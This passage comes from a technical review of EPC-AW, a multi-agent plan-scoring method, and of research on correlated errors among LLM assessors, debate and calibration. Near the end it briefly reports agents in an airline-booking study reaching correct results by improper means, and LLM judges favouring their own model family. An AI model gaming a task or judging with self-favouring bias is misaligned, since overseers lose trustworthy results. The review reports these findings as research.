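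| Qwen3-14B, no repair | 45.60% | 36.50% | 42.00% | 6.29% |
| Qwen3-14B, rollback | 48.80% | 42.50% | 51.00% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B, EPC-AW | 56.80% | 48.50% | 58.00% | 11.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no repair | 48.80% | 43.00% | 49.00% | 7.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, rollback | 53.60% | 47.50% | 57.00% | 10.24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, EPC-AW | 62.40% | 52.00% | 63.00% | 15.75% |

With both models, EPC-AW averaged about 11 points higher accuracy than no repair and 6 points higher than rollback. These figures probably come from single runs, because every accuracy corresponds to a whole number of questions, such as 71 out of 125, and averages of three runs would rarely all do that. Even so, EPC-AW came first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

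Wang and colleagues also varied the number of candidate plans, testing one, three, five, seven and nine. Accuracy was lowest with one candidate, rose most between one and three, and kept rising by smaller amounts up to nine. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from having some diversity among the plans. But using a single candidate disables both parts of EPC-AW. IPS has no alternatives to choose from, and CESR never writes a lesson because the Planner and IPS cannot choose different plans. The rise from one candidate to three could therefore come from either part.

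### Lower scores than the original AgentFlow

EPC-AW answered only 15.22% of the GAIA questions correctly, or about 19 of 127. Li and colleagues had already tested AgentFlow on the same sets of questions, using Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. They also trained a version of the Planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the run ended in a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Original AgentFlow, 7B | No repair, 30B | EPC-AW, 30B | AgentFlow with trained Planner, 7B |
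|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 58.4% | 48.3% | 58.1% | 69.6% |
| 2Wiki | 60.0% | 39.0% | 51.8% | 77.2% |
| HotpotQA | 51.3% | 48.3% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Musique | 19.2% | 9.3% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| GAIA | 17.2% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 33.1% |
| MedQA | 76.0% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 36.5% | 46.3% | 57.0% |

The no-repair baseline is supposed to be AgentFlow, but it scored lower than the original, untrained AgentFlow on all six benchmarks despite using a larger model. EPC-AW made up most of the difference but still scored below the original on five of the six.

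One likely reason is the search tool. Wang and colleagues replaced Google's official search service with a program that collects the top ten results through the Chrome browser, because they suspected a stronger language model was contributing to the official results. They also filtered out pages from Hugging Face, which hosts copies of many benchmarks. Both are good precautions, but they could lower the scores. The model may matter too, since Qwen3-Coder is designed for programming.

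EPC-AW's 9.75-point gain may be smaller with a better search tool, because a weaker tool fails more often and so gives a system that learns from failed searches more to correct. Testing EPC-AW with the original search service would show how much of the gain depends on the search tool.

Training the Planner raised AgentFlow's accuracy on GAIA by about 16 points, to 33.1%. That gain is twice what EPC-AW achieved over its own baseline. When Li and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write the plans, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 5.8 points, compared with 17.2 for training. These figures date from October 2025, and none of the models is close to the strongest available a year later. A stronger model might write fewer weak plans for a check to catch, or it might be better at catching them.

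### How CESR writes a constraint

CESR carries lessons from one round to the next. It works as follows:

1. The system notes which of the nine candidates the Planner itself scored highest.
2. IPS chooses a plan, which the Executor carries out and the Diagnoser checks.
3. If the Planner's favourite and the plan chosen by IPS are different, the Diagnoser writes a short constraint. Its inputs are the two plans and the shared memory.
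4. The system adds the constraint to the Planner's private memory, where it can influence the plans for every later round.

EPC-AW treats the difference in step 3 as a sign of overconfidence but never tests this directly, because it does not execute the plan the Planner scored highest. Ties also add some noise, since the Planner gives nine plans whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and at least two must match. If several plans share the top score, CESR may write a constraint even though the Planner gave both plans being compared the same score.

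In one example from Bamboogle, the Planner relied on a particular page on ScienceDirect, a site for scientific articles, to open and provide primary evidence. The Executor got nothing usable from it. The resulting constraint required the Planner, after a tool or URL fails, to check other routes before relying on them and to revise the plan towards sources it could reach and verify.

This plan was infeasible if the article was behind a paywall, but it failed by bad luck if the site was down for a minute, and the constraint does not distinguish between these cases.

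The example also fits the formal description of CESR poorly. The Executor carries out only plans that IPS has chosen, so IPS must have chosen the ScienceDirect plan. The useful evidence came from the page failing to load, not from differences in how the agents scored the plan. The same is true of the Theranos run, Wang and colleagues' other example. IPS should have chosen a different plan there if it had flagged the repeated searches as weakly grounded. In both examples CESR seems to have learned from failed execution, which a system could do without scoring plans.

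The lessons also have little time to take effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, AgentFlow averaged 4.4 turns on 2Wiki and 5.4 on GAIA, with a limit of ten. If EPC-AW's runs are about as long, a constraint written in the second round can influence only two or three later plans. That may be enough, because switching sources once can decide whether a short run succeeds.

### Which part produced the gains

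Wang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of EPC-AW on four benchmarks. One version had neither IPS nor CESR, and the other had only IPS. In a separate comparison, they replaced IPS with mean-score aggregation (MSA). They don't state whether that version still used CESR, but it presumably did, because the IPS figures in the same comparison are those of the full system.

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA |
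|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither IPS nor CESR | 45.87% | 40.00% | 51.33% | 10.24% |
| IPS only | 46.67% | 36.83% | 49.00% | 10.24% |
| MSA with CESR | 56.27% | 52.33% | 50.67% | 11.55% |
| IPS with CESR (full EPC-AW) | 58.13% | 51.83% | 61.00% | 15.22% |

Adding IPS alone changed accuracy by +0.80 points on Bamboogle, −3.17 on 2Wiki, −2.33 on HotpotQA and 0.00 on GAIA. Across all 552 questions, the version with IPS got about eight fewer right, which is well within sampling error. The test therefore gives no evidence that choosing plans by IPS helps by itself, although it could have missed a small benefit.

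Adding CESR to IPS raised accuracy by 11.47, 15.00, 12.00 and 4.98 points respectively, or about 63 more correct answers in total. In the ablation, only the version with both parts clearly outperformed the version with neither.

Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because IPS alone makes the system too cautious to explore, particularly on tasks that need a lot of searching, while CESR turns that caution into useful guidance. This is possible, but they report no measure of exploration, such as how many different sources the agents consulted. The result on GAIA is also weak evidence against the explanation, because GAIA depends heavily on search and IPS alone did no harm there.

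A simpler explanation is that most of the gain comes from the constraints. The results for MSA with CESR partly support this. On Bamboogle and 2Wiki, that version was 10.40 and 12.33 points more accurate than the version with neither part, about as much as the full system gained. On HotpotQA, however, it was 0.67 points less accurate, and on GAIA it gained only 1.31 points. CESR therefore seems to help with either selection rule on Bamboogle and 2Wiki, but mainly in combination with IPS on HotpotQA and GAIA.

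The ablation does not test CESR without cross-agent selection. Such a version could compute the IPS choice and write constraints as usual, but always execute the Planner's top-ranked plan. If it matched the full system, choosing plans by IPS would be unnecessary. Another control could write a constraint after every failed round, using only the plan and its result. If this did equally well, the system would not need cross-agent scores at all.

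### IPS against the mean score

Comparing MSA with IPS is the most direct test of whether averaging hides useful disagreement. The table gives the differences as numbers of questions per run.

| Benchmark | MSA | IPS | Difference in points | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 56.27% | 58.13% | +1.86 | +2.3 of 125 |
| 2Wiki | 52.33% | 51.83% | −0.50 | −1 of 200 |
| HotpotQA | 50.67% | 61.00% | +10.33 | +10.3 of 100 |
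| GAIA | 11.55% | 15.22% | +3.67 | +4.7 of 127 |

IPS got about 16 more questions right out of 552, and ten of those were in HotpotQA, the smallest benchmark. On the other three benchmarks combined, it got six more right out of 452, a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

A difference of ten questions out of 100 is more convincing when the two rules had different outcomes on fewer questions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions each rule solved that the other missed. Suppose that in a single run IPS solved 15 questions that MSA missed and missed five that MSA solved. An exact sign test, which gives the probability that 20 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.04. If IPS gained 25 questions and lost 15, the difference would still be ten, but p would be 0.15. On GAIA, even the most favourable split in a single run, with five questions gained and none lost,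 gives p = 0.06. Running each question three times reduces the random variation between runs, but it doesn't show how the rules would do on other questions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of task. They write that agents disagree more on HotpotQA and GAIA, which require several steps of reasoning and exploration, and that averaging masks this disagreement, so the system chooses overconfident plans. They describe 2Wiki as mainly a search benchmark, on which the average is good enough. This distinction is less clear than they suggest, because 2Wiki questions also require several steps, and elsewhere they group GAIA with 2Wiki as dominated by search.

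The EPC-AW paper gives no figures for how much the agents disagreed on each benchmark, although EPC-AW collects the three scores needed to calculate this for every plan. If the explanation is right, the scores should differ more on HotpotQA and GAIA than on 2Wiki, and among plans with the same high mean score, those with a large spread should fail more often. IPS should also avoid those plans more often than MSA does, but this prediction needs checking because the IPS formula does not consistently penalise disagreement.

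A stronger test would save the system's state whenever MSA and IPS choose different plans, then execute both plans from that point. A person with the answer key could judge whether each result met its sub-goal. This would compare the two choices without the effects of later rounds.

Those later effects could be large, because the selection rule also determines when CESR writes a constraint. The Planner's own scores make up a third of the mean, so MSA will often select the Planner's top choice, in which case CESR writes no constraint. IPS compares each agent's scores with its predictions instead of rewarding high scores, so it probably departs from the Planner's top choice more often and produces more constraints. Part of the advantage on HotpotQA could come from those extra constraints rather than from better choices within a round, which would fit the finding that IPS alone did not help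 there. An easy first check would be to count the constraints under each rule.

### Task accuracy is not calibration

Wang and colleagues conclude that EPC-AW improves calibration, but they report only the accuracy of the final answers, with no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for the feasibility scores. They infer better calibration from the larger number of correct answers. The constraints may instead have led the Planner to better sources, while the assessors kept giving most plans a 4 and became no better at recognising the ones that fail.

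The runs should contain enough data to measure this. Every round produces three scores for the executed plan and the Diagnoser's verdict on whether the result met the plan. Three runs of each of the 1,052 questions, with several rounds per run, give thousands of scored plans with outcomes. Calculating the AUROC of the mean score, the lowest score, the spread and the IPS score would show which best predicts failure. People would have to check a sample of the verdicts, because the Diagnoser runs on the same model as the other agents and also scores the plans. Executing some of the rejected plans would also help, since only executed plans have outcomes.

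### Tests on web, coding and customer-service tasks

No one appears to have published an independent replication of EPC-AW as of October 2026. Several other 2026 studies test parts of the same idea, but none compares a plan's outcome with the scores that agents with different notes gave it before execution.

The nearest equivalent for web tasks is in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, which compared majority voting over sampled actions with selection by an arbiter, a further call to the same model. The agent sampled five next actions at each step. The arbiter read the current page and the list of distinct actions, including how many samples supported each, and chose one. Several arbiters could also vote.

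| Selection method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| One arbiter | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Ten arbiters | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| Twenty arbiters | 42.0% | 29.3% |

On WebArena-Lite, the best result beat majority voting by less than four tasks out of 165. The gain was much larger on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, although those figures come from a single run graded by another language model. Majority voting was also a weak baseline there. Executing a single sampled action did better (22.6%), perhaps because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

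Sampled actions disagreed more in failed runs, with higher entropy and a smaller difference in frequency between the two most common actions, especially in later steps. Task difficulty probably explains some of this, as it did in Mehta's study of repeated runs. Arbiters helped most when the samples disagreed, but they sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all the samples supported. Calling them only on contested steps improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling heavily at every step.

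These results support using disagreement among samples to decide when a choice needs further review. They are weaker evidence for using disagreement across agents, because every arbiter used the same model and saw the same page.

*Coding tasks.* *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* found that agreement can be high even when every option is bad. The experiment started from 12 saved points where agents had already failed a command-line task. From each point, an agent could retry the step, verify the current result or hand over to another agent, and the experiment ran each option eight times. When each option ran once, independent trials with GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on which options were best 85.4% of the time, but the chosen options succeeded in 1.4% of new attempts. All the agreement came from trials in which every option failed and therefore tied for first place.

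More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the required protocol, so the success rates are unusually low. But the underlying problem is general, because a record of which option is ahead after each trial cannot show whether the best option is any good. For example, two options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce a record statistically identical to that of two options that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. Swapping successes with failures in the second pair, and then swapping the two options, changes their success rates to 90% and 80% but leaves the difference in their number of successes the same after every trial.

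Plan selection has a similar weakness, because IPS always picks one of the nine plans, even if none of them can work. Detecting when all nine would fail requires scores with a fixed meaning, such as probabilities of success checked against outcomes.

Scores assigned before execution have been weak predictors of performance on coding tasks. *Lean4Agent* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge agent workflows from their descriptions and compared its judgements with the results of a formal verification method. The two mostly agreed on tasks about understanding papers. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5's judgements matched only weakly with both the formal checks and the workflows' actual performance. The judgements often reflected what a workflow explicitly described but missed which information would be available at each step. Gaps of this kind can be hard to see in a weakly grounded plan.

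Assessors have more evidence when they judge finished runs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the work among six LLM roles, which extract the claims in a run, design tests for them, carry out the tests and review the evidence. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was more accurate than the strongest competing LLM judge. Adding it to a working agent's loop also raised the agent's success on three benchmarks. The roles can execute code to find a counterexample, which an assessor cannot do for an unexecuted plan.

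*Customer-service tasks.* A system can also change what an agent does without changing how often it succeeds. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents plans that differed only in which of two useful records to read first. Swapping the priority changed the probability that an agent read a given record first by 67 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. In a separate test of 1,080 complete runs, they compared agents with and without such plans. The differences in success ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points, and every confidence interval for the retail and airline tasks included zero.

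Both plans in each pair were feasible, so a large effect on success was unlikely. The result is still relevant to plan selection because it shows that the agents followed the plan's immediate priority, whereas agents in the study by Oota and colleagues often departed from longer plans. If a scoring rule is only used to choose between two good orders of work, even following the chosen plan closely will not help.

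Testing plan scores on customer-service tasks also requires reliable judgements of which runs succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of judging 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and found that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure. The verdicts of one LLM judge also changed with the information in its prompt. The same plan scores for the same runs could therefore look badly calibrated against one evaluator and well calibrated against another.

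## When agents agree because they share an error

Suppose three assessors each miss a bad plan 30% of the time, meaning that they rate it feasible. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad plan 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that half the time the three share one judgement, perhaps because they rely on the same wrong belief about what Wikipedia contains, and otherwise judge independently. The chance that all three miss the plan is then

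0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 16%

which is six times as high, although no single assessor has become less accurate. The correlation between any two assessors' mistakes is 0.5.

Sharing a judgement also makes disagreement rarer, which matters for a check that treats disagreement as a warning.

| Scores for a bad plan | Independent | Shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 3% | 16% |
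| The assessors disagree | 63% | 32% |
| All three reject | 34% | 52% |

How much reassurance a unanimous approval gives also depends on how often the assessors approve good plans. Say half of all plans are bad, and each assessor approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. After one approval, there is a 25% chance that the plan is bad. Three approvals cut this to 4% if the assessors judge independently, but only to 17% if they share a single judgement on half of the plans. Two approvals and one rejection leave a 44% chance in both cases, because assessors can disagree only when they judge independently. In this simple model, correlated errors weaken the evidence from agreement but not from disagreement.

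Adding assessors doesn't help much either. With ten of them, the chance that all miss a bad plan is still 15%, because they all miss it when the judgement they share is wrong.

Errors can be correlated even if the assessors judge each plan independently. Suppose a third of bad plans are misleading, and each assessor misses 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%, but all three assessors miss the same bad plan 17% of the time because their mistakes are concentrated on the misleading ones.

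### Agreement among samples from one model

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement among a model's answers predicts whether they are correct. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the share of answers that agreed and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

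The correlation was positive in every case, so agreement is somewhat informative. It was least informative for GPT-4.1, the largest model, whose samples agreed the most. The table shows the GPQA results.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | At least 80% agreement | Wrong at that agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% of entries | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% of entries | 36% |
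| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% of entries | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% of entries | 48% |

An entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of all entries and 48% of those with high agreement, so answers with high agreement were only slightly less likely to be wrong. For the mini model, the figures were 48% and 36%.

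GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, dates from early 2025 and does not reason at length before answering. A smaller check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern, using ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed with each other more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make agreement seem a less reliable sign of correctness than it is.

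Part of the agreement came from the position of the answers rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content as before on only 56%, and the mini model on 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Assessors running on the same model could likewise agree on a plan partly because of its place in the list.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to find out why wrong samples agree. For each question, they used the other participants' runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong results on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The rest may come from differences between the participants' prompts. In a further test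 on five open-weight models with a fixed sampling procedure, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

This matches the example of the misleading plans. The samples are independent, but on some questions the model's most likely answer is wrong, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of how likely that answer is.

### Agreement across models

Using several models should help if their wrong preferences differ. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open-weight models from three families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. They asked 100 questions each on reading comprehension, common sense and future events, plus 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Every question had two possible answers. They drew 25 answers per question from each model and also pooled the five models' answers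 into 125 votes.

They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- the majority vote
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each respondent expected the answer to be
- the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted

No method consistently beat a single answer. On the reading questions, for example, a majority vote raised the smaller GPT-OSS model's score from 74% to 80%, but changed the other four models' scores by about two points or less. On the questions about the future, every method did about as well as guessing.

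On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted was right 80% of the time, so the surprise signal usually favored the wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the signal is unreliable because its direction depends on the benchmark. An appendix to their paper reports large gains from the surprisingly popular rule on these same questions, but the accuracy figures for the individual models show no such gains.

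The 80% is less striking given how hard the questions were. Single answers were right only 10–28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Reversing each model's majority vote would have been right on roughly 71–91% of the questions, depending on the model. The makers of the exam had also screened out questions that leading models could answer, which favours questions on which models share an error. The result shows that models can be wrong together, but the 35 questions were selected to be hard for models, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

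The models were also much better at predicting how other models would vote than at determining whether an answer was correct, and this finding is more relevant to EPC-AW. If these models are typical, the predictions that IPS relies on could be accurate and still be weak evidence of whether the plan can work.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts and misconceptions. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models were still correlated, by up to 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, but a shared habit might, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string. If the strings used all the usual keyboard characters, about three-quarters of them would contain a capital A, B, C or D by chance. Such habits are likely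 to matter most when an assessor must score a plan without any evidence about it.

The restriction to two-option questions also affects the results. Two models that are both wrong on such a question must agree, whereas on an open question they may give different wrong answers and leave the correct one with the most votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, describe two-option questions as the most favourable setting for voting. Whether a plan is feasible is a two-option question, so their results are probably a better guide to scoring plans than to generating them.

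Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. About five matches would be expected from how often each model picked each letter.

Studies of LLM judges express the problem as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average verdict is as reliable as that of

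n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three assessors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, estimated an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them worth 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0–2.5 votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

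### When a second model exposes a confident error

Different models don't always make the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which one model gives nearly the same answer every time, so comparing its samples doesn't reveal when it is wrong. In these cases, other models disagreed with it more when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

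Their measure compares the meaning of answers, using a similarity score that is 1 for two answers that mean the same. They average the similarity between pairs of answers from the model under test, then between its answers and those of other models. The second average subtracted from the first gives the gap:

gap = similarity within the model − similarity to other models

Suppose a model always gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, so its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other. If the other models mostly give other years and its similarity to them is 0.3, the gap is 0.7. A second model that gives varying answers might have a similarity of 0.5 among its own answers and 0.4 to the others. Its gap is 0.1, because its uncertainty is already visible in its own samples.

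Hamidieh and colleagues add this gap to the disagreement within the model, which is 1 minus the model's similarity to itself. The self-similarity cancels out, so the total is 1 minus the model's similarity to other models. In the example, the totals are 0.7 and 0.6.

The experiments tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten datasets. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. On every dataset, the total had a higher average AUROC than disagreement within one model. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA. On short factual questions, using the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those last two figures are still low, and all the models tested are now old.

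The gap did not work well by itself. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how the error rate changes as a system answers more questions, starting with those it is surest of. On this measure, the gap was worse than disagreement within one model on seven of the ten datasets, while the total was better than either on all ten. So it seems best to add a second model to the check while still counting the first model's own uncertainty.

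The method works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase in similar ways. It works less well when there are many good answers, as in writing summaries, because two models can differ without either being wrong. Proposing a plan is more like writing a summary, so the method looks more promising for comparing models' judgments of a plan than for comparing the plans they propose. Several models would judge whether the same plan can reach its sub-goal, and the system would look for plans that the Planner's own model approves every time but the other models doubt.

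These results are compatible with correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.35, models often make the same mistakes, but they also make many that they don't share, and a second model can expose those.

### How communication changes agreement

Agents that read one another's answers can correct mistakes, but they can also spread them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, separated the two effects by running the same agents with and without communication. They made 20 agents by combining four open-weight models with five prompting styles, such as answering directly or reasoning step by step. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, independently or in one of four arrangements. In a debate, each agent saw all the others' answers once and could revise its own. In a chain, the agents answered in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers.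 In the other two arrangements, agents passed their answers to one central agent or up through the levels of a tree.

Huang and colleagues then estimated how much each factor added to the correlation between two agents' successes and failures. Two agents that used different models and prompting styles and answered independently had a correlation of 0.35.

| Factor | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.10 |
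| Same prompting style | 0.01 |
| Chain | 0.18 |
| Debate | 0.12 |
| Tree | 0.07 |
| Central agent | 0.01 |

The agents' errors became more correlated as the agents saw more answers. The estimated effect of sharing a model, 0.10, is less certain because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that this factor explains 0.00% of the variation in correlation.

Average accuracy can hide how agents change their answers during debate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, debate made 26% of the initially correct agents wrong and 11% of the initially wrong agents correct. Accuracy still rose by three points because most agents had started out wrong. The vote count after debate doesn't show which agents corrected themselves and which adopted another agent's mistake.

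Communication doesn't always worsen calibration. When Huang and colleagues treated the winning answer's vote share as a probability, the expected calibration error was 0.15 after debate, 0.18 for independent votes and 0.19 for chains. Independent vote shares are often underconfident because the wrong answers may be scattered, so an answer with half the votes may be right much more than half the time. Debate probably reduces that underconfidence on some questions and creates overconfidence on others. The same vote share therefore implies a different chance of being right depending on whether the agents talked before voting.

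Huang and colleagues built CAGE-CAL to account for shared errors. For each question, it represents the agents as a network whose links record which agents saw each other's answers and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on similar past questions. A second network represents the same agents answering without communication. A trained model compares the two networks and estimates the probability that the winning answer is correct.

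Across the five benchmarks, CAGE-CAL averaged an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the vote share, and an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.18. Ordinary recalibration alone lowered the vote share's ECE to 0.07, so CAGE-CAL's larger improvement is in discrimination. Most of that gain came from the first network, which reached an AUROC of 0.81 without the second. Adding the comparison with independent answers raised this by less than 0.01.

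Much of the overall gain also came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the AUROC was 0.90 for CAGE-CAL and 0.66 for the vote share. That benchmark mixes 23 kinds of task with different answer formats, and CAGE-CAL receives a summary of each agent's answer, so it may partly be learning which kinds of task are hard. Using CAGE-CAL for plans would require many past plans with known outcomes and a separate round of independent scores.

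*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) is closer to scoring plans, because its agents judged work they were given. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct. Before seeing each other's verdicts, they were unanimous on only 25%. Each model then saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and after one round almost no disagreement was left. Replacing any one judge's vote with the result of running the code would then not have changed the majority verdict on any piece of code.

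More rounds of debate make this worse. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reflecting alone. Debate also consistently increased how often all three agents settled on the same wrong answer.

Agents would benefit from keeping good changes of mind and blocking bad ones. Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), points out that a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so an agent can't recognise harmful changes without knowing whether its original answer was right. The best signals of whether that answer was right had AUROCs of 0.64–0.89 across six model families. Hu's agents saw only how many peers had chosen each answer, not their arguments, and were about 2.2 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when the wrong panel was unanimous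 as when it was mixed. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 did not help groups that mostly started out wrong.

Arguments might help more than counts alone, since an assessor could report a search that the others had not seen. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents corrected errors far more often when they engaged with valid counterarguments, but that weaker agents tended to defer to the majority. Assessors could get the benefit of counterarguments by exchanging evidence without revealing their scores.

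### Ways to make assessors differ

*Model family.* Using models from different companies is the best-supported way to reduce correlated errors, but the gain is modest. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for effective votes, three assessors from one family would be worth 1.5 independent ones, and three from different families 1.8. Choosing assessors from outside the Planner's family also avoids some favouritism, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested preferred answers from their own family.

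The second model does not have to be as strong as the first. Hamidieh and colleagues found that adding a single model less than half the size of the one under test still improved AUROC. This makes it practical to add an outside assessor to a system like EPC-AW.

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, sharing a prompting style added almost nothing to the correlation, so giving agents different styles would barely reduce it. *SynthAVE* similarly found that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. However, the prompting styles Huang and colleagues tested only changed how an agent reasoned. EPC-AW's role descriptions give the agents different jobs, and telling one to look for reasons a plan would fail might have a larger effect.

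Raising the temperature helps even less. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

*Information.* Of these methods, only giving assessors different evidence can correct an error caused by a missing fact. Switching models would not reveal that an earlier search for the northern bridge had failed. Suppose two assessors each miss a bad plan 30% of the time and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, so both miss it 19.5% of the time. A third has the record of the failed search and misses the plan only 5% of the time. If its remaining errors are independent of the others', all three miss the plan about 1% of the time.

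This works only if the system gives weight to the third assessor's low score. Dividing up the evidence can also make a group less accurate. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds part of the information that a group needs. Groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that held all the information. The assessors therefore need a way to pool their evidence before the system decides, unless they all get the important facts and the variety comes from using different models.

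### From answers to plans

Nearly all of these correlations come from models that answered questions or judged finished work. They may not apply to feasibility scores, because assessors may be wrong about plans for different reasons. A model that answers from memory makes mistakes that come from its training, which differs somewhat between companies. An assessor often overrates a plan because its notes lack a fact. If all the assessors have the same notes, they all lack that fact, and their errors could be more correlated than those in the question-answering studies. If the notes contain clear evidence against the plan, the correlation could be lower.

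The difficulty of the benchmarks also matters. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam consist of questions that even specialists find hard, while many of an agent's plans are simple look-ups. Agreement should be a better sign that a plan is correct when the plan is a look-up, but those plans also need checking least.

Studies of agents offer some indirect evidence of shared errors. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 runs and found the same kinds of failure in different model families, including acting on a guess when the agent could have checked, which is close to executing a weakly grounded plan. In *DeployBench* (2026), five models tried to get published research software running. They failed 181 times in total, and there were 19 tasks that none of them completed. If each model attempted each task once and the failures were independent, we would expect at most ten such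 tasks. Some tasks were harder than others, but an assessor that has to predict success faces the same problem, since plans that mislead it are likely to mislead its peers too.

Changing the agent's design while keeping its model may not help much. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compared two Claude-based agents with different designs on GAIA and found that they made largely the same kinds of error.

There is also some evidence that different models make different errors. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), researchers read 131 airline-booking runs in which an agent had reached the right result by improper means. The most common type of violation was different for each of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Models that make different mistakes might notice different problems in a plan, although an agent's own mistakes are only a rough guide to what it would overlook in another agent's work.

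A developer can use a system's logs to measure how correlated the assessors' errors are. The developer would take the executed plans that proved unworkable and count how many each assessor had approved and how many all of them had approved. If three assessors each approved 30% of these plans and all three approved 16%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessors. The count must use scores the assessors gave before they saw one another's.

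## Deciding what to do with a doubtful plan and checking calibration

If three assessors' scores for a plan have a standard deviation of 1.2, a developer needs to know how often earlier plans with similar disagreement failed to estimate how likely this one is to fail. The developer can then decide what to do with the plan by weighing the harm of a failure against the harm of a delay.

### From disagreement to a probability

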